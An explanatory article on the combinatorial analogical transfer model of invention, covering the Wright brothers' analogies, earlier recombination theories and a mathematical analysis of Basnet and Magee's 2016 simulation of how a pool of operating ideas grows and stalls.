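# Combinatorial analogical transfer: how recombining existing ideas can speed up invention

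## What it means to invent by combining and transferring ideas

Combinatorial analogical transfer is a model of how technology progresses. In the model, inventors take ideas that already work in one field, apply them to problems in another and combine them with further ideas. Each success adds to the ideas that later inventors can use. Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee presented the model in 2016 to explain why many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Its name combines two older concepts. Analogical transfer comes from the psychology of problem-solving. Recombination, which means making new ideas or devices from existing ones, has been a theme in economics and sociology for more than a century.

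### Carrying an idea from one problem to another

In an analogy, the same relations hold within two sets of things, even if the things look nothing alike. For example, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) notes in *Analogy* that people often reason about electric current as if it were flowing water. In analogical transfer, a person solves a problem by recalling a familiar case, which psychologists call the base, and using it to work out an unfamiliar one, the target. Gentner divides this process into retrieval (the base comes to mind), mapping (the person matches the parts of the base to the parts of the target by the roles they play) and evaluation (the person checks whether the resulting inference holds in the target).

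The Wright brothers' method of controlling an aircraft is a good example because it drew on three analogies and the brothers left letters and sworn testimony describing how they developed it. When they took up flight in 1899, they judged that others had more or less solved the problems of building wings and light engines. That left balance, which in Wilbur Wright's view "constituted the problem of flight itself". The historian Tom Crouch quotes that testimony in Centennial of Flight's *The Experiments of 1899*.

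The Wright brothers made and sold bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. A bicycle is unstable, so its rider must constantly make small corrections to stay upright, leaning and steering together in a turn. Most would-be aviators were trying to build an aircraft that would right itself and need its pilot only to change direction or height. Crouch describes this contrast in Invention & Technology's *How the Bicycle Took Wing*. The Wrights treated the pilot like a bicycle rider and accepted an unstable aircraft that a skilled person could keep level. The analogy was imperfect because an aircraft can also tip its nose up or down, and Crouch compares the pilot's extra burden to that of a unicyclist.

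Cycling gave the Wright brothers the idea of a pilot who balances the machine, but the means of tilting it came from birds. In a May 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), Wright (1900) reported that buzzards tipped by a gust seemed to level themselves by twisting their wingtips. With the rear edge of one tip turned up and the other down, he wrote, the bird becomes "an animated windmill" and rolls about the line from its head to its tail. The windmill is the third analogy, and it supplies the mechanism, because vanes set at an angle to the wind turn the shaft they sit on.

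The brothers took longer to find a way to build this. Orville proposed mounting the wings on axles with meshing gears, but Wilbur rejected the design as too heavy and too hard to fit into a sound structure. Then, in July 1899, Wilbur noticed that he could twist a small square paper tube he was handling. If two opposite faces stood for the upper and lower wings of a biplane, the whole frame could twist while staying stiff from side to side. Within days he built a kite this way, with a five-foot span, and flew it. According to Orville's later account, the kite promptly lifted whichever wing met the wind at the larger angle.

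This story is simpler than the evidence for it. The brothers reconstructed much of the sequence more than a decade later, for patent suits in which the dates mattered. Orville also later denied that birds had taught them anything new; he recalled that they thought out a principle and then watched to see whether birds used it too. Wilbur's letter shows that he cited the buzzards as grounds for the design in 1900, but not whether the observation or the idea came first. The brothers were also not the first to draw the cycling analogy. James Means, a retired shoe manufacturer who edited *The Aeronautical Annual*, had published it in 1896: "to learn to fly, one must learn to balance." Having the right base in memory was not enough, since thousands of Americans made bicycles in that decade, as Crouch points out, and only two of them invented the airplane.

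Analogies differ in how far apart the base and target are. The Wrights took the two-decked layout of their glider from one that Chanute and his colleague Augustus Herring had tested in 1896 and 1897, which is a near analogy because both are gliders. Birds are a more distant base, though they share flight with gliders. A bicycle doesn't fly, and almost nothing carries over from it except the relation between an unstable machine and the person balancing it. It is therefore towards the far end, although some design researchers class it as middling, and no sharp line separates near from far. Distance matters because people tend to recall cases that resemble the problem on the surface. Gentner reports that people often fail to think of a distant case with the right structure, even when it is in their memory.

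### Combining ideas and combining parts

No single analogy was enough for the invention. The control system combined ideas from all three: a pilot who balances continuously, wing tips that twist in opposite directions, and a braced frame that allows the twist. This is recombination of ideas found by analogical transfer.

The Wrights mostly combined ideas. They transferred some bicycle hardware to the aircraft, notably the chain drive, but Crouch considers this a minor contribution and remarks that other wood- or metalworking trades would have taught them more about construction. The valuable transfer was a principle of control, which no bicycle part embodies in a form that could be attached to a wing. A physical part is useful in a new machine only if its size, strength and connections suit the machine, whereas an idea can take a new physical form each time, and using it in one place does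 not remove it from another. For this reason, Basnet and Magee's model combines operating ideas, which are pieces of know-how that make a device work or work better, and treats the device itself separately.

### A short history of the combination theory

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter saw combination as the driver of economic change. He was writing about it by 1911, and he later wrote that "innovation consists in carrying out new combinations", which Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, quote in their review of the field. Schumpeter focused on the entrepreneur who brings a novelty to market and said much less about how the novelty arises.

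The American sociologist William Ogburn added the idea of feedback in 1922. He supposed that human mental ability stays nearly constant, so the rate of invention depends chiefly on what a society already has to invent with. For example, nobody could have invented the streetcar with the materials and skills of the last ice age. Since inventions are mainly recombinations of existing elements, each one adds to the stock of elements and so increases the number of combinations still to try. *William Fielding Ogburn*, an appreciation by the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan in *Technology and Culture*, adds that Ogburn saw a certain inevitability in invention once the stock is adequate, and took the many cases of independent, simultaneous invention as proof. In one of the best known cases, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both arrived at the telephone in 1876.

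In 1929 the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher proposed a theory of how a single invention comes about, later known as cumulative synthesis. He drew on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees, which in the right conditions picked up a stick to reach fruit beyond their grasp. Usher divided invention into four steps. The inventor perceives a problem, the necessary elements come together by luck or by long trial and error (Usher called this "the setting of the stage"), an act of insight produces a solution, and in a critical revision the inventor masters the solution and fits it to its surroundings. In 1964 the writer Arthur Koestler gave the name "bisociation" to the joining of two frames of thought that people normally keep apart. His contribution was to stress that a creative combination draws on sources that seem unrelated.

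In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) found Usher's account "frustratingly vague" because the decisive step depends on a fortunate arrangement of events or thoughts. Arthur described invention as linking a purpose with a natural effect that can serve it. An inventor may start with a need and look for an effect, or start with a newly found effect and see a use for it. The link creates further problems, because the device needs working parts, each with its own purpose, and some parts may themselves require inventions. A jet engine needs a compressor, the compressor needs a system to bleed off pressure surges, and the process continues until every remaining problem has a known solution. On this view, technologies consist of other technologies, five or six layers deep. Arthur also rejected the idea that radical inventions come from random variation of older devices,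 noting that radar did not emerge from accidental changes to the radio circuits of the 1930s.

Arthur defines invention more narrowly than Basnet and Magee do. He uses the word only for a device that achieves its purpose by a new principle, so he classes James Watt's separate condenser, which greatly improved Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, as an improvement rather than an invention. In Basnet and Magee's terms, the condenser is an operating idea like any other because it made the engine work better.

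Analogy entered economics separately, through the economic historian Gary Magee's theory of invention, which centred on analogical transfer. He proposed it first in a University of Melbourne working paper, *Rethinking Invention* (Magee, 2002), and then in a journal article of the same title (Magee, 2005). He defined analogical transfer as retrieving information and experience from one known situation to solve an entirely different one, and he used it to connect the scattered factors that might explain how much a society invents. Gary Magee is a different person from Christopher Magee, who co-authored the 2016 model.

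Theories of invention by combination have always had to explain how inventors choose what to combine. Felin and Singell calculate that fifty elements allow more than a quadrillion different combinations. Nearly all of them would be useless, so inventors need a way to find the few worth trying. Felin and Singell think people are guided mostly by their own theories about causes, but analogy can guide them too. An inventor who sees flight as a problem of balance will look at other things that balance and ignore most of the other combinations. Basnet and Magee represent this search with a single number, the probability that an attempted combination works, without trying to describe how inventors search.

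### Facts about nature and know-how

Arthur insisted on the difference between an effect and its use. For example, radio waves naturally bounce off metal, and people came up with the idea of using the echo to detect aircraft. Basnet and Magee, following historians of technology such as Joel Mokyr, similarly divide knowledge in their model into Understanding and Operations. Understanding is knowledge of nature, including scientific principles, regularities and the properties of materials, and Operations is knowledge of how to make things work.

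Total internal reflection illustrates the difference. When light travelling through a dense transparent material reaches the boundary with a less dense one, part of it normally escapes. If the light strikes at a large enough angle from the perpendicular, the boundary reflects all of it. The threshold is called the critical angle, and for ordinary glass in air it is about 42 degrees. Total internal reflection belongs to Understanding because it is a fact about light and contains no instruction to do anything.

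In a long thin glass fibre, light that enters one end at a suitable angle hits the wall beyond the critical angle and reflects from wall to wall until it reaches the far end. The fibre that guides light is an operating idea. It is also a basic idea, the model's term for one that puts a natural effect to use for the first time. A derived idea is one that inventors make by combining earlier operating ideas. Operating ideas belong to no single industry, and engineers have used total internal reflection in telecommunications, in fluorescence microscopes and in taking fingerprints.

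Inventors have often made an effect work before anyone could explain it, so the model must allow for technology that is more than applied science.

### Three ways for a stock of ideas to grow

Ogburn compared the accumulation of inventions to compound interest, but qualified the comparison because inventions differ so much in importance. Steam power led to many other inventions, while he thought the turbine led to far fewer. The comparison also leaves unclear what exactly is speeding up, as an example with small numbers shows.

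Three hypothetical stocks of ideas each start with 100 ideas and gain 10 in the first year. The first grows linearly, so it gains 10 ideas every year. The second grows exponentially, so it gains 10 per cent every year. The third grows hyperbolically, so its percentage growth rate rises with its size. In this example the rate rises in proportion, from 10 per cent at 100 ideas to 20 per cent at 200.

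| Type of growth | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | New ideas in year 10 | Growth in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 110 | 150 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Exponential | 110 | 161 | 259 | 24 | 10% |
| Hyperbolic | 110 | 180 | 613 | 184 | 43% |

Write $N$ for the size of the stock and $t$ for time. Linear growth means that $dN/dt$, the rate of gain, is constant. Exponential growth means $dN/dt = rN$ with a fixed $r$, and the stock then doubles every $\ln 2 / r$ years however large it gets. Hyperbolic growth of the kind in the table means $dN/dt = cN^2$, which gives

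$$N(t) = \frac{N_0}{1 - cN_0t},$$

where $N_0$ is the starting stock. The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(cN_0)$, and there the formula gives infinity. With the numbers above and continuous growth, the stock takes five years to double from 100 to 200, then two and a half years, then one and a quarter, and the whole endless series of doublings fits inside ten years. (The table adds new ideas only once a year, which is why it still shows a finite number in year 10.) No real stock of ideas can become infinite, so something must break the pattern before the date arrives.

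"Acceleration" can therefore mean a rise in the number of new ideas per year or a rise in the percentage growth rate. The exponential stock accelerates only in the first sense, from 10 new ideas in the first year to 24 in the tenth, while the hyperbolic stock accelerates in both. The percentage rate can also rise once and then settle. A society whose growth rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent a year cuts its doubling time from about 700 years to 35, and it may then keep growing exponentially at the new rate.

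Ogburn himself shifts between the two meanings. He expected roughly exponential accumulation because the number of possible combinations rises with the stock of elements. But doubling the stock from ten elements to twenty more than quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 45 to 190. If inventors tried a fixed share of all the pairs and a fixed share of those attempts worked, growth would be hyperbolic. For growth to be exponential, the number of combinations inventors actually try must rise only in proportion to the stock.

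## How the pool of ideas grows in Basnet and Magee's model

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) assume that the number of combinations inventors try rises in proportion to the number of ideas they already have. In a computer simulation, they combine operating ideas from a pool in pairs and count the ideas in the pool after each step. Basnet's MIT doctoral thesis from the same year, *Modeling technical performance change using design fundamentals*, sets out the same model.

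### One step of the simulation

The simulation starts with a pool of only a few basic ideas, such as the glass fibre that guides light. In each step, inventors pair up ideas from the pool and try to make a new idea from each pair. Every pair has the same probability $P$ of success. If ideas *a* and *b* yield a new idea *d*, *d* joins the pool, and in a later step an inventor may combine it with *c* to get *e*. A failed attempt changes nothing, and no idea drops out of the pool.

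Basnet and Magee define an operating idea broadly, to include the principle behind a device, a patent claim, a trick for fitting components together or a trade secret. Since no idea belongs to a single industry, inventors can pair any two, and this is how analogical transfer enters the model. However, the simulated ideas have no content, so the model cannot distinguish a near analogy from a distant one. Its calculations would be the same if inventors paired ideas at random instead of by analogy.

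Basnet and Magee allow $N/2$ attempts per step in a pool of $N$ ideas because each attempt uses two ideas and they want each idea to take part in one attempt per step on average.

In their main example, the pool starts with 10 basic ideas and $P$ is 0.25. The first step has five attempts, which produce 1.25 new ideas on average and bring the pool to 11.25. The larger pool allows 5.6 attempts in the second step, which bring the pool to 12.66. A real run contains only whole ideas, and chance matters a lot while the pool is small. About one run in four produces no new idea in the first step. Early luck also persists, because a run that gains an extra idea at the start can make more attempts later.

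On average, then, the pool after one more step is

$$N(t+1) = N(t) + P\,\frac{N(t)}{2} = N(t)\left(1 + \frac{P}{2}\right).$$

Each step multiplies the pool by the same factor, $1 + P/2$. Starting from $N_0$ ideas, the pool after $t$ steps is

$$N(t) = N_0\left(1+\frac{P}{2}\right)^t = N_0\,e^{Kt}, \qquad K = \ln\left(1+\frac{P}{2}\right).$$

$K$ is the continuous growth rate. With $P = 0.25$, the pool grows by 12.5 per cent per step, so $K = \ln 1.125 = 0.118$ and the pool doubles every $\ln 2/K = 5.9$ steps. Basnet and Magee's simulation gave $K = 0.116 \pm 0.005$. This agreement with the formula confirms that the program follows the equations, but it is not evidence about real inventors.

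When $P$ is small, $K$ is close to $P/2$. The attempt rule limits the pool's growth to 50% per step, even if every attempt succeeds. The starting number of ideas has no effect on $K$. A pool that starts with 20 ideas stays twice as large, on average, as one that starts with 10, and both double every 5.9 steps.

### Where the exponential growth comes from

A growing pool contains far more pairs than inventors try. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, so five attempts cover a ninth of them. A thousand ideas form 499,500 pairs, so 500 attempts cover about a thousandth. The steep rise in possible combinations therefore leaves inventors plenty of pairs to try but does not set the growth rate.

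The pool's growth rate depends on how many attempts inventors make. Suppose a society can make only five attempts per step, whatever the size of its pool. Its inventors still make every new idea from old ones and add each success to the pool. With $P = 0.25$, they gain an average of 1.25 ideas per step, so the pool grows linearly. The table compares this society with the one in Basnet and Magee's example.

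| Steps completed | Pool with $N/2$ attempts per step | Attempts in the next step | Pool with five attempts per step | Growth of that pool in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 7.1% |
| 12 | 41 | 21 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 24 | 169 | 84 | 40 | 3.1% |
| 36 | 694 | 347 | 55 | 2.3% |

Both societies invent by combination, and both have the same success probability. Only the one whose effort grows with its pool gets exponential growth. The exponential therefore comes from the attempt rule, and combination alone does not produce it. (Some other models assume that attempts rise faster than the pool, which makes growth faster than exponential.)

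Basnet and Magee call growing effort a "potentially important and non-obvious assumption" and write that growth "would be choked off if inventive attempts did not increase over time".

In Basnet and Magee's model, effort grows because the pool does, but in reality it might grow independently of the pool, for instance because the population grows. If attempts rose by 4 per cent per step regardless of the pool, the number of new ideas per step would also rise by 4 per cent, and the pool's growth rate would approach 4 per cent whatever the value of $P$. If inventors became twice as good at choosing combinations, the pool would be larger but would grow no faster in the long run. Under Basnet and Magee's rule, the same improvement would double the growth per step from 12.5 to 25 per cent. Exponential growth in ideas is consistent with both cases, so it cannot be used to determine which one is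 right.

### Evidence that inventive effort grows

Basnet and Magee leave a rigorous test of the assumption to later work. They defend the assumption by pointing to roughly exponential growth in US patents, in research and development (R&D) spending and in the number of engineering graduates worldwide.

For patents, Basnet and Magee cite *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, an analysis of US patents from 1790 to 2010 by Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014). The number of patents grew exponentially until about 1870, and Basnet and Magee describe the growth since then as slower but still exponential. Patent counts measure successful attempts, so they can stand in for effort only if the share of attempts that succeed stays constant, which is another of the model's assumptions. The slowdown around 1870 is also hard to reconcile with the model, because a constant $P$ and a fixed attempt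 rule give a single growth rate for all time.

More recent patent counts show different trends. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports in *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2026) that patent applications worldwide rose by 6 per cent in 2025 to a record 3.9 million, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. But international applications, which let inventors take a first step towards protection in many countries with a single filing, grew by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). In the United States, patents granted to American businesses fell by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). All these figures depend partly on firms' decisions about whether and where to file, so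 none of them directly measures how much people try to invent.

R&D spending is closer to what the model needs, because it pays for failures as well as successes. Gowder, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, reports that US spending rose by about 1,670 per cent after inflation in the 70 years from 1955. That is about 4 per cent a year. Spending rose slightly faster in the last ten of those years, by 56 per cent in total. These figures fit roughly exponential growth.

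They are far below the rate in Basnet and Magee's example, though. In their later runs a step is one year, and effort growing by 12.5 per cent a year would have increased about 3,800-fold over the same 70 years. Basnet and Magee chose $P = 0.25$ to keep the computation manageable and did not estimate it from data, so the mismatch doesn't refute the model. With yearly steps, a $P$ of about 0.08 would give growth of 4 per cent. But the model cannot predict the speed of progress until someone measures $P$ and the length of a step independently.

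China's R&D spending has grown at close to the pace in the example. The think tank ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) reports growth of more than 12 per cent a year after inflation since 2004, over three times the American rate. But the model has a single pool open to everyone, so the relevant figure is the world's total effort, and a country that is catching up can raise its spending much faster than the world as a whole. In the OECD countries, which are mostly rich and do not include China, R&D spending grew by 2.6 per cent after inflation in both 2023 and 2024 (OECD, 2026).

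Growth in spending overstates growth in attempts if each attempt becomes more expensive, for example because researchers' pay rises. Counting engineers avoids this problem, but many engineers do not invent, and those who do may try more or fewer combinations than their predecessors.

Effort also cannot grow faster than the economy for long. R&D already takes 3.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to the National Science Board. If R&D grew by 12.5 per cent a year in an economy growing by 3 per cent, it would take up all of GDP in less than 40 years. The number of attempts could keep growing faster than the economy only if each attempt became cheaper.

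American R&D spending has mostly grown along with the economy. ITIF's *Federal Government's R&D Intensity Fallen by 50 Percent Since 1964* (2026) reports that total US R&D spending as a share of GDP rose by only 22 per cent between 1964 and 2024. Effort may have grown with the pool because new ideas made the country richer and the extra income paid for more attempts. But the economy also grew for other reasons, such as a larger workforce, and R&D spending would have risen with it anyway. Basnet and Magee treat theories of economic growth as outside their scope, so their model doesn't link ideas to effort through income. The spending record supports their assumption that effort keeps growing, but it gives much weaker support to the stronger assumption that effort grows in proportion to the pool and because of it.

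### Delays, larger combinations and a changing success rate

In the model, every inventor in the world can use a new idea as soon as it exists. In practice, ideas spread more slowly because of distance, secrecy and regulation, and Basnet and Magee warn that their model cannot be used to study such delays. A fixed delay would slow growth but leave it exponential. If each new idea took five extra steps to become available, the pool in their example would eventually grow by about 8.4 per cent per step instead of 12.5.

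The model also simplifies invention by letting ideas combine only in pairs, whereas the Wright brothers' control system joined three. Simulated inventors could reach such a system by combining two of the ideas and adding the third later, but only if the first two already formed a usable idea.

US patent records suggest that inventions have become more complex. Patent examiners label what is new in each patent with one or more technology codes. Youn and colleagues found that nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12 per cent at the end of their data. The average number of codes per patent has also slowly risen. The pairs-only rule could still hold, because a code is not the same thing as an operating idea, and an inventor may reach a patent with four codes through a series of pairwise steps.

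Basnet and Magee argue that larger combinations would not change their main findings as long as effort keeps growing, and a simple variant of the model supports this. If every attempt used three ideas and each idea still took part in one attempt per step, there would be $N/3$ attempts and the pool would grow by a factor of $1 + P/3$ each step. With $P = 0.25$, it would double every 8.7 steps instead of every 5.9. The growth would still be exponential, though a combination of three ideas might well be less likely to work.

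The assumption of a constant $P$ matters more, because changing it can change the type of growth. As the pool grows, $P$ might rise if inventors learn from experience which combinations tend to work, or fall if they use up the best combinations first. If $P$ fell to 0.05 and stayed there, the pool would still grow exponentially but would take 28 steps to double. If $P$ instead halved every time the pool doubled, the falling success rate would exactly cancel the rising number of attempts, and growth would be linear even under Basnet and Magee's attempt rule. Failed attempts seldom leave a public record, so it is hard to find out how $P$ has changed.

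### Why the pool stops growing

With the rules so far, inventors could make endless ideas out of two. They could combine *a* with *b*, combine the result with *a*, combine that with *b* and so on, and each result would count as new. Basnet and Magee consider this unrealistic, so they add the constraint that a derived idea may use each basic idea only once. Inventors may still combine *a* with *b* and then add *c*, but they may not add *b* again.

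This constraint puts a ceiling on the pool. Each idea now corresponds to a selection of basic ideas, namely the ones that went into it. Any given basic idea is either in the selection or not, so $n$ basic ideas allow $2^n$ selections. One of these is empty, which leaves a ceiling of

$$2^n - 1.$$

Three basic ideas, for example, allow seven ideas in total: *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ac*, *bc* and *abc*.

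| Basic ideas ($n$) | Ceiling ($2^n - 1$) | Steps to the ceiling at the full growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 39 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 92 |

Basnet and Magee give the ceilings but not the times, which follow from the growth formula by solving $n(1+P/2)^t = 2^n - 1$ for $t$ with $P = 0.25$. A typical run would take longer because growth slows before the pool reaches its ceiling.

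Each additional basic idea doubles the ceiling, but the time needed to reach it rises much more slowly, because a pool growing at the full rate doubles in only 5.9 steps. With twenty basic ideas, the ceiling is about a thousand times higher than with ten, but the pool could reach it only 53 steps later.

Growth slows near the ceiling because more and more attempts fail to add a new idea. When the pool contains only the 10 basic ideas, any two of them can form a new combination. Later, many pairs have a basic idea in common, so the constraint rules them out. In a nearly full pool, only about one random pair in eighteen has no basic idea in common, and most of those pairs would yield a combination that already exists. In Basnet and Magee's simulation, the size of the pool therefore follows an S-curve over time, growing exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levelling off at 1,023 ideas.

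In some earlier models, improvement levelled off for a similar reason. Basnet and Magee cite John Muth's 1986 model, in which factory workers search at random for better techniques within a fixed set of possibilities. As they find the good ones, further improvements become rarer and eventually stop.

The maximum number of ideas depends on what counts as a different idea. In the formula $2^n - 1$, all ideas made from the same basic ideas count as one, so joining *a* to *b* and then adding *c* is the same as joining *b* to *c* and then adding *a*. The constraint on repeated use doesn't require this. If the order of assembly mattered, five basic ideas would allow 225 ideas instead of 31, and ten would allow about 62 million instead of 1,023. The formula may well set the maximum too low, because engineers can build different devices by arranging the same principles in different ways.

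A higher ceiling would only postpone the end of growth. At the full rate, a pool that starts with ten basic ideas would reach even a ceiling of 62 million in about 133 steps. To keep growing after that, it would need new basic ideas, which in the model come from advances in science.

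## How science and the starting stock of ideas decide between halting and steady growth

In Basnet and Magee's full model, science supplies new basic ideas, which raise the maximum number of operating ideas, and technology supplies the instruments that scientists need. The simulation therefore tracks a measure of scientific understanding and the number of operating ideas, and either can limit the growth of the other.

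### How understanding grows

The simulated science has ten fields, each with a fitness value that represents how much its theories can explain and predict. Basnet and Magee took the fitness value from a 2013 model of innovation by the computational social scientist Robert Axtell and colleagues. The program first draws each field's fitness at random between 0 and 1, so the total, $F_U$, starts at 5 on average.

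New theories come from combining fields. When two fields with fitness $f_1$ and $f_2$ combine, the program draws the new theory's fitness from a triangular distribution between 0 and $f_1+f_2$, so values near either end are rare. If the new theory is fitter than the weaker of the two old ones, it replaces that one. Otherwise nothing changes, so $F_U$ never falls.

Suppose the two fields have fitness 0.4 and 0.6, so the new theory's fitness lies between 0 and 1. If the triangle is symmetric, the new theory has a 68 per cent chance of beating 0.4, and $F_U$ rises by about 0.14 on average, counting failures as zero gain. If both fields were ten times as fit, the average gain would be ten times as large. Because gains rise in proportion to existing fitness, $F_U$ grows roughly exponentially.

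### How technology limits science and science feeds technology

Basnet and Magee consider it unrealistic that scientists could improve their theories forever just by combining them, so they cap total fitness in proportion to the size of the idea pool:

$$F_U(t) \le Z_F\,N(t),$$

where $Z_F$ is a constant. The pool stands in for the instruments available to scientists. Here Basnet and Magee follow the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who argued that new instruments cause scientific revolutions more often than new ways of thinking do. They also cite the science writer John Gribbin's example of lens grinding, a craft that served spectacle wearers before it gave astronomers better telescopes.

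Records of major discoveries support the view that science depends on tools. *Discovery tools*, an analysis of all 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes from 1901 to 2022, classes 149 of them as methods or tools. The ten most influential, which include the electron microscope and X-ray diffraction, each led to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. *Redefining the scientific method* calls sophisticated methods or instruments necessary for discovery in contemporary science. But both works start from successful discoveries, so they provide little evidence on how often a missing instrument prevented a discovery.

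They also don't support the assumption that the limit on science rises in proportion to the whole pool of ideas. In the model, a better bottle cap raises that limit as much as the electron microscope does. If ten tools matter so much more than the rest, a count of all operating ideas is a poor measure of what scientists can observe.

The link from science to technology works through a threshold. The program compares $F_U$ now with its value at $t_{\text{prev}}$, the time when the last basic idea appeared. A new basic idea joins the pool once

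$$\frac{F_U(t)}{F_U(t_{\text{prev}})} \ge R.$$

With $R = 3$, for example, understanding must triple before science yields another basic idea, so new basic ideas arrive more often when $R$ is low. Each one can immediately be combined with everything in the pool, and it roughly doubles the maximum number of ideas, $2^n-1$.

### Nine runs with different settings

Basnet and Magee ran the model with three starting stocks (5, 10 or 20 basic ideas) and three thresholds ($R$ = 1.5, 3 or 5). They fixed the success probability at 0.25 and treated each step as one year. Without a ceiling, the pool would grow at $K = 0.118$. They repeated each setting seven times to estimate how much the growth rate varied by chance.

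In the table, 5B3R means starting with 5 basic ideas and a threshold of 3. The fit column gives $R^2$, which measures how closely the pool followed an exponential curve, where 1 is a perfect fit. It is unrelated to the threshold $R$.

| Run | Average growth rate $K$ (± 2 standard deviations) | Fit ($R^2$) | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5B1.5R | 0.123 ± 0.011 | 0.998 | Steady |
| 5B3R | 0.055 ± 0.019 | 0.959 | Halts repeatedly |
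| 5B5R | 0.039 ± 0.007 | 0.943 | Halts repeatedly, for longer |
| 10B1.5R | 0.122 ± 0.011 | 0.997 | Steady |
| 10B3R | 0.115 ± 0.007 | 0.998 | Steady |
| 10B5R | 0.117 ± 0.007 | 0.983 | Steady at first, halts later |
| 20B1.5R | 0.116 ± 0.007 | 0.998 | Steady |
| 20B3R | 0.116 ± 0.009 | 0.998 | Steady |
| 20B5R | 0.119 ± 0.016 | 0.998 | Steady |

Seven of the nine average rates match 0.118 within the chance variation. The other two belong to runs that started with few basic ideas and gained new ones slowly. Their pools reached the ceiling, stopped until a new basic idea arrived, grew to the new ceiling and stopped again. 5B1.5R also started with only five ideas, but new ones came fast enough that its pool never reached the ceiling.

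Basnet and Magee conclude that steady growth needs a large starting stock, frequent new basic ideas, or a moderate amount of both. This is true of the nine runs, but the two factors are not interchangeable over longer periods.

### Why a large starting stock only postpones the halts

The following derivation is not in Basnet and Magee's paper, though it uses only their rules. Let $g$ be the growth rate of $F_U$. Understanding then takes $\ln R/g$ years to grow by a factor of $R$, so that is the time between new basic ideas. Since each one doubles the ceiling, the ceiling grows at an average rate of

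$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln R / g} = \frac{g\,\ln 2}{\ln R}.$$

A pool that keeps hitting its ceiling can grow no faster than this. Its success probability no longer matters, because inventors use up the available combinations and then wait for science. $g$ can therefore be calculated from the two halting runs. For 5B3R, $0.055 \times \ln 3/\ln 2$ gives 0.087, and for 5B5R, $0.039 \times \ln 5/\ln 2$ gives 0.091. The runs have different thresholds but give nearly the same growth rate of understanding, about 0.09, as they should if the explanation is right.

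Growth stays steady in the long run only if the ceiling grows at least as fast as the pool would without one. This requires $g\ln 2/\ln R \ge K$, or

$$R \le 2^{\,g/K}.$$

With $g = 0.09$ and $K = 0.118$, the limit is about 1.7, which means science must produce at least one new basic idea in the 5.9 years the pool takes to double. The starting stock is not part of this condition and affects only how long a pool can grow before it first reaches the ceiling.

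| Threshold $R$ | Years between new basic ideas | Long-run growth rate of the pool | First halt, starting with 5 ideas | Starting with 10 | Starting with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.118 | Never | Never | Never |
| 3 | 12 | 0.057 | Year 22 | Year 69 | Year 169 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.039 | Year 16 | Year 51 | Year 133 |

At $R = 5$, each additional basic idea in the starting stock adds roughly eight years of steady growth. By this calculation, 10B3R, 20B3R and 20B5R looked steady because they ended before they reached their ceilings. If they had run longer, all three would have slowed to the rate of the five-idea runs with the same threshold.

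### How well the derivation fits the runs

5B5R halts for longer than 5B3R, and 10B5R grows smoothly for a long time before its first halt, as Basnet and Magee describe. The numbers are less certain than this pattern, because a fitted average includes the early years, when even a pool that later halts grows at the full rate. With five basic ideas, the pool grows from 5 ideas to 31 in about 15 years during this early period. This raises the average above the long-run rate, especially in a short run.

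Basnet and Magee don't say how many years they simulated. If the runs lasted 100 years, a $g$ of about 0.075 would reproduce both halting averages, and the highest $R$ that allows steady growth would be about 1.55. If they lasted 65 years, $g$ would be about 0.06 and the limit about 1.4, and even 5B1.5R would begin to halt around year 80. The limit of 1.7 is therefore an upper estimate, and the three runs with $R = 1.5$ may be closer to halting than they appear.

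The same calculation fits 10B5R less well. It gives an average rate of about 0.10 over 65 years or 0.07 over 100 years, but the reported rate is 0.117 ± 0.007. The reported rate is also hard to reconcile with Basnet and Magee's own account of the run, since a pool that stops growing at one ceiling after another should average less than the full rate. The reported rate may be higher because they fitted the curve mainly to the smooth part of the run.

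The derivation also assumes that a pool grows at the full rate until it reaches its ceiling. If inventors paired ideas at random, growth would slow much sooner, because no derived idea may use the same basic idea twice. A pool of 10,000 ideas made from 20 basic ones is at only 1 per cent of its ceiling, but even if it contained only the simplest combinations, about two thirds of random pairs would share a basic idea and so fail. A 20-idea run growing at the full rate reaches this size after about 53 years. The runs apparently lasted longer than that, since 10B5R had time to reach several ceilings, yet the 20-idea runs show no slowdown. Either the simulated inventors avoid forbidden pairs or the program stops counting new ideas at the ceiling.

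### How often science supplies a basic idea

The model's results depend heavily on how often science makes a new basic idea possible, and patents offer some evidence on this. Han and Magee (2017), in *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, examined 605,212 US patents from 1976 to 2013. The patents covered 44 technological domains, such as magnetic information storage, where a domain is a group of devices that serve one function using one body of knowledge. They cited 395,338 scientific papers, but Han and Magee knew of only one case in which new science led more or less directly to a new technology, the spin-valve sensor for magnetic storage. The sensor came from a discovery that later won a Nobel prize. Han and Magee thought there might be a handful of other cases.

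A handful may be consistent with the model. With $g = 0.09$, simulated science would produce about eight basic ideas in 37 years at $R = 1.5$ and about two at $R = 5$. The comparison is loose because nobody has calibrated the simulated years against real ones, and because an effect may reach engineers through textbooks or colleagues without being cited. The count is too rough to distinguish eight from two, a difference that matters a great deal in the model.

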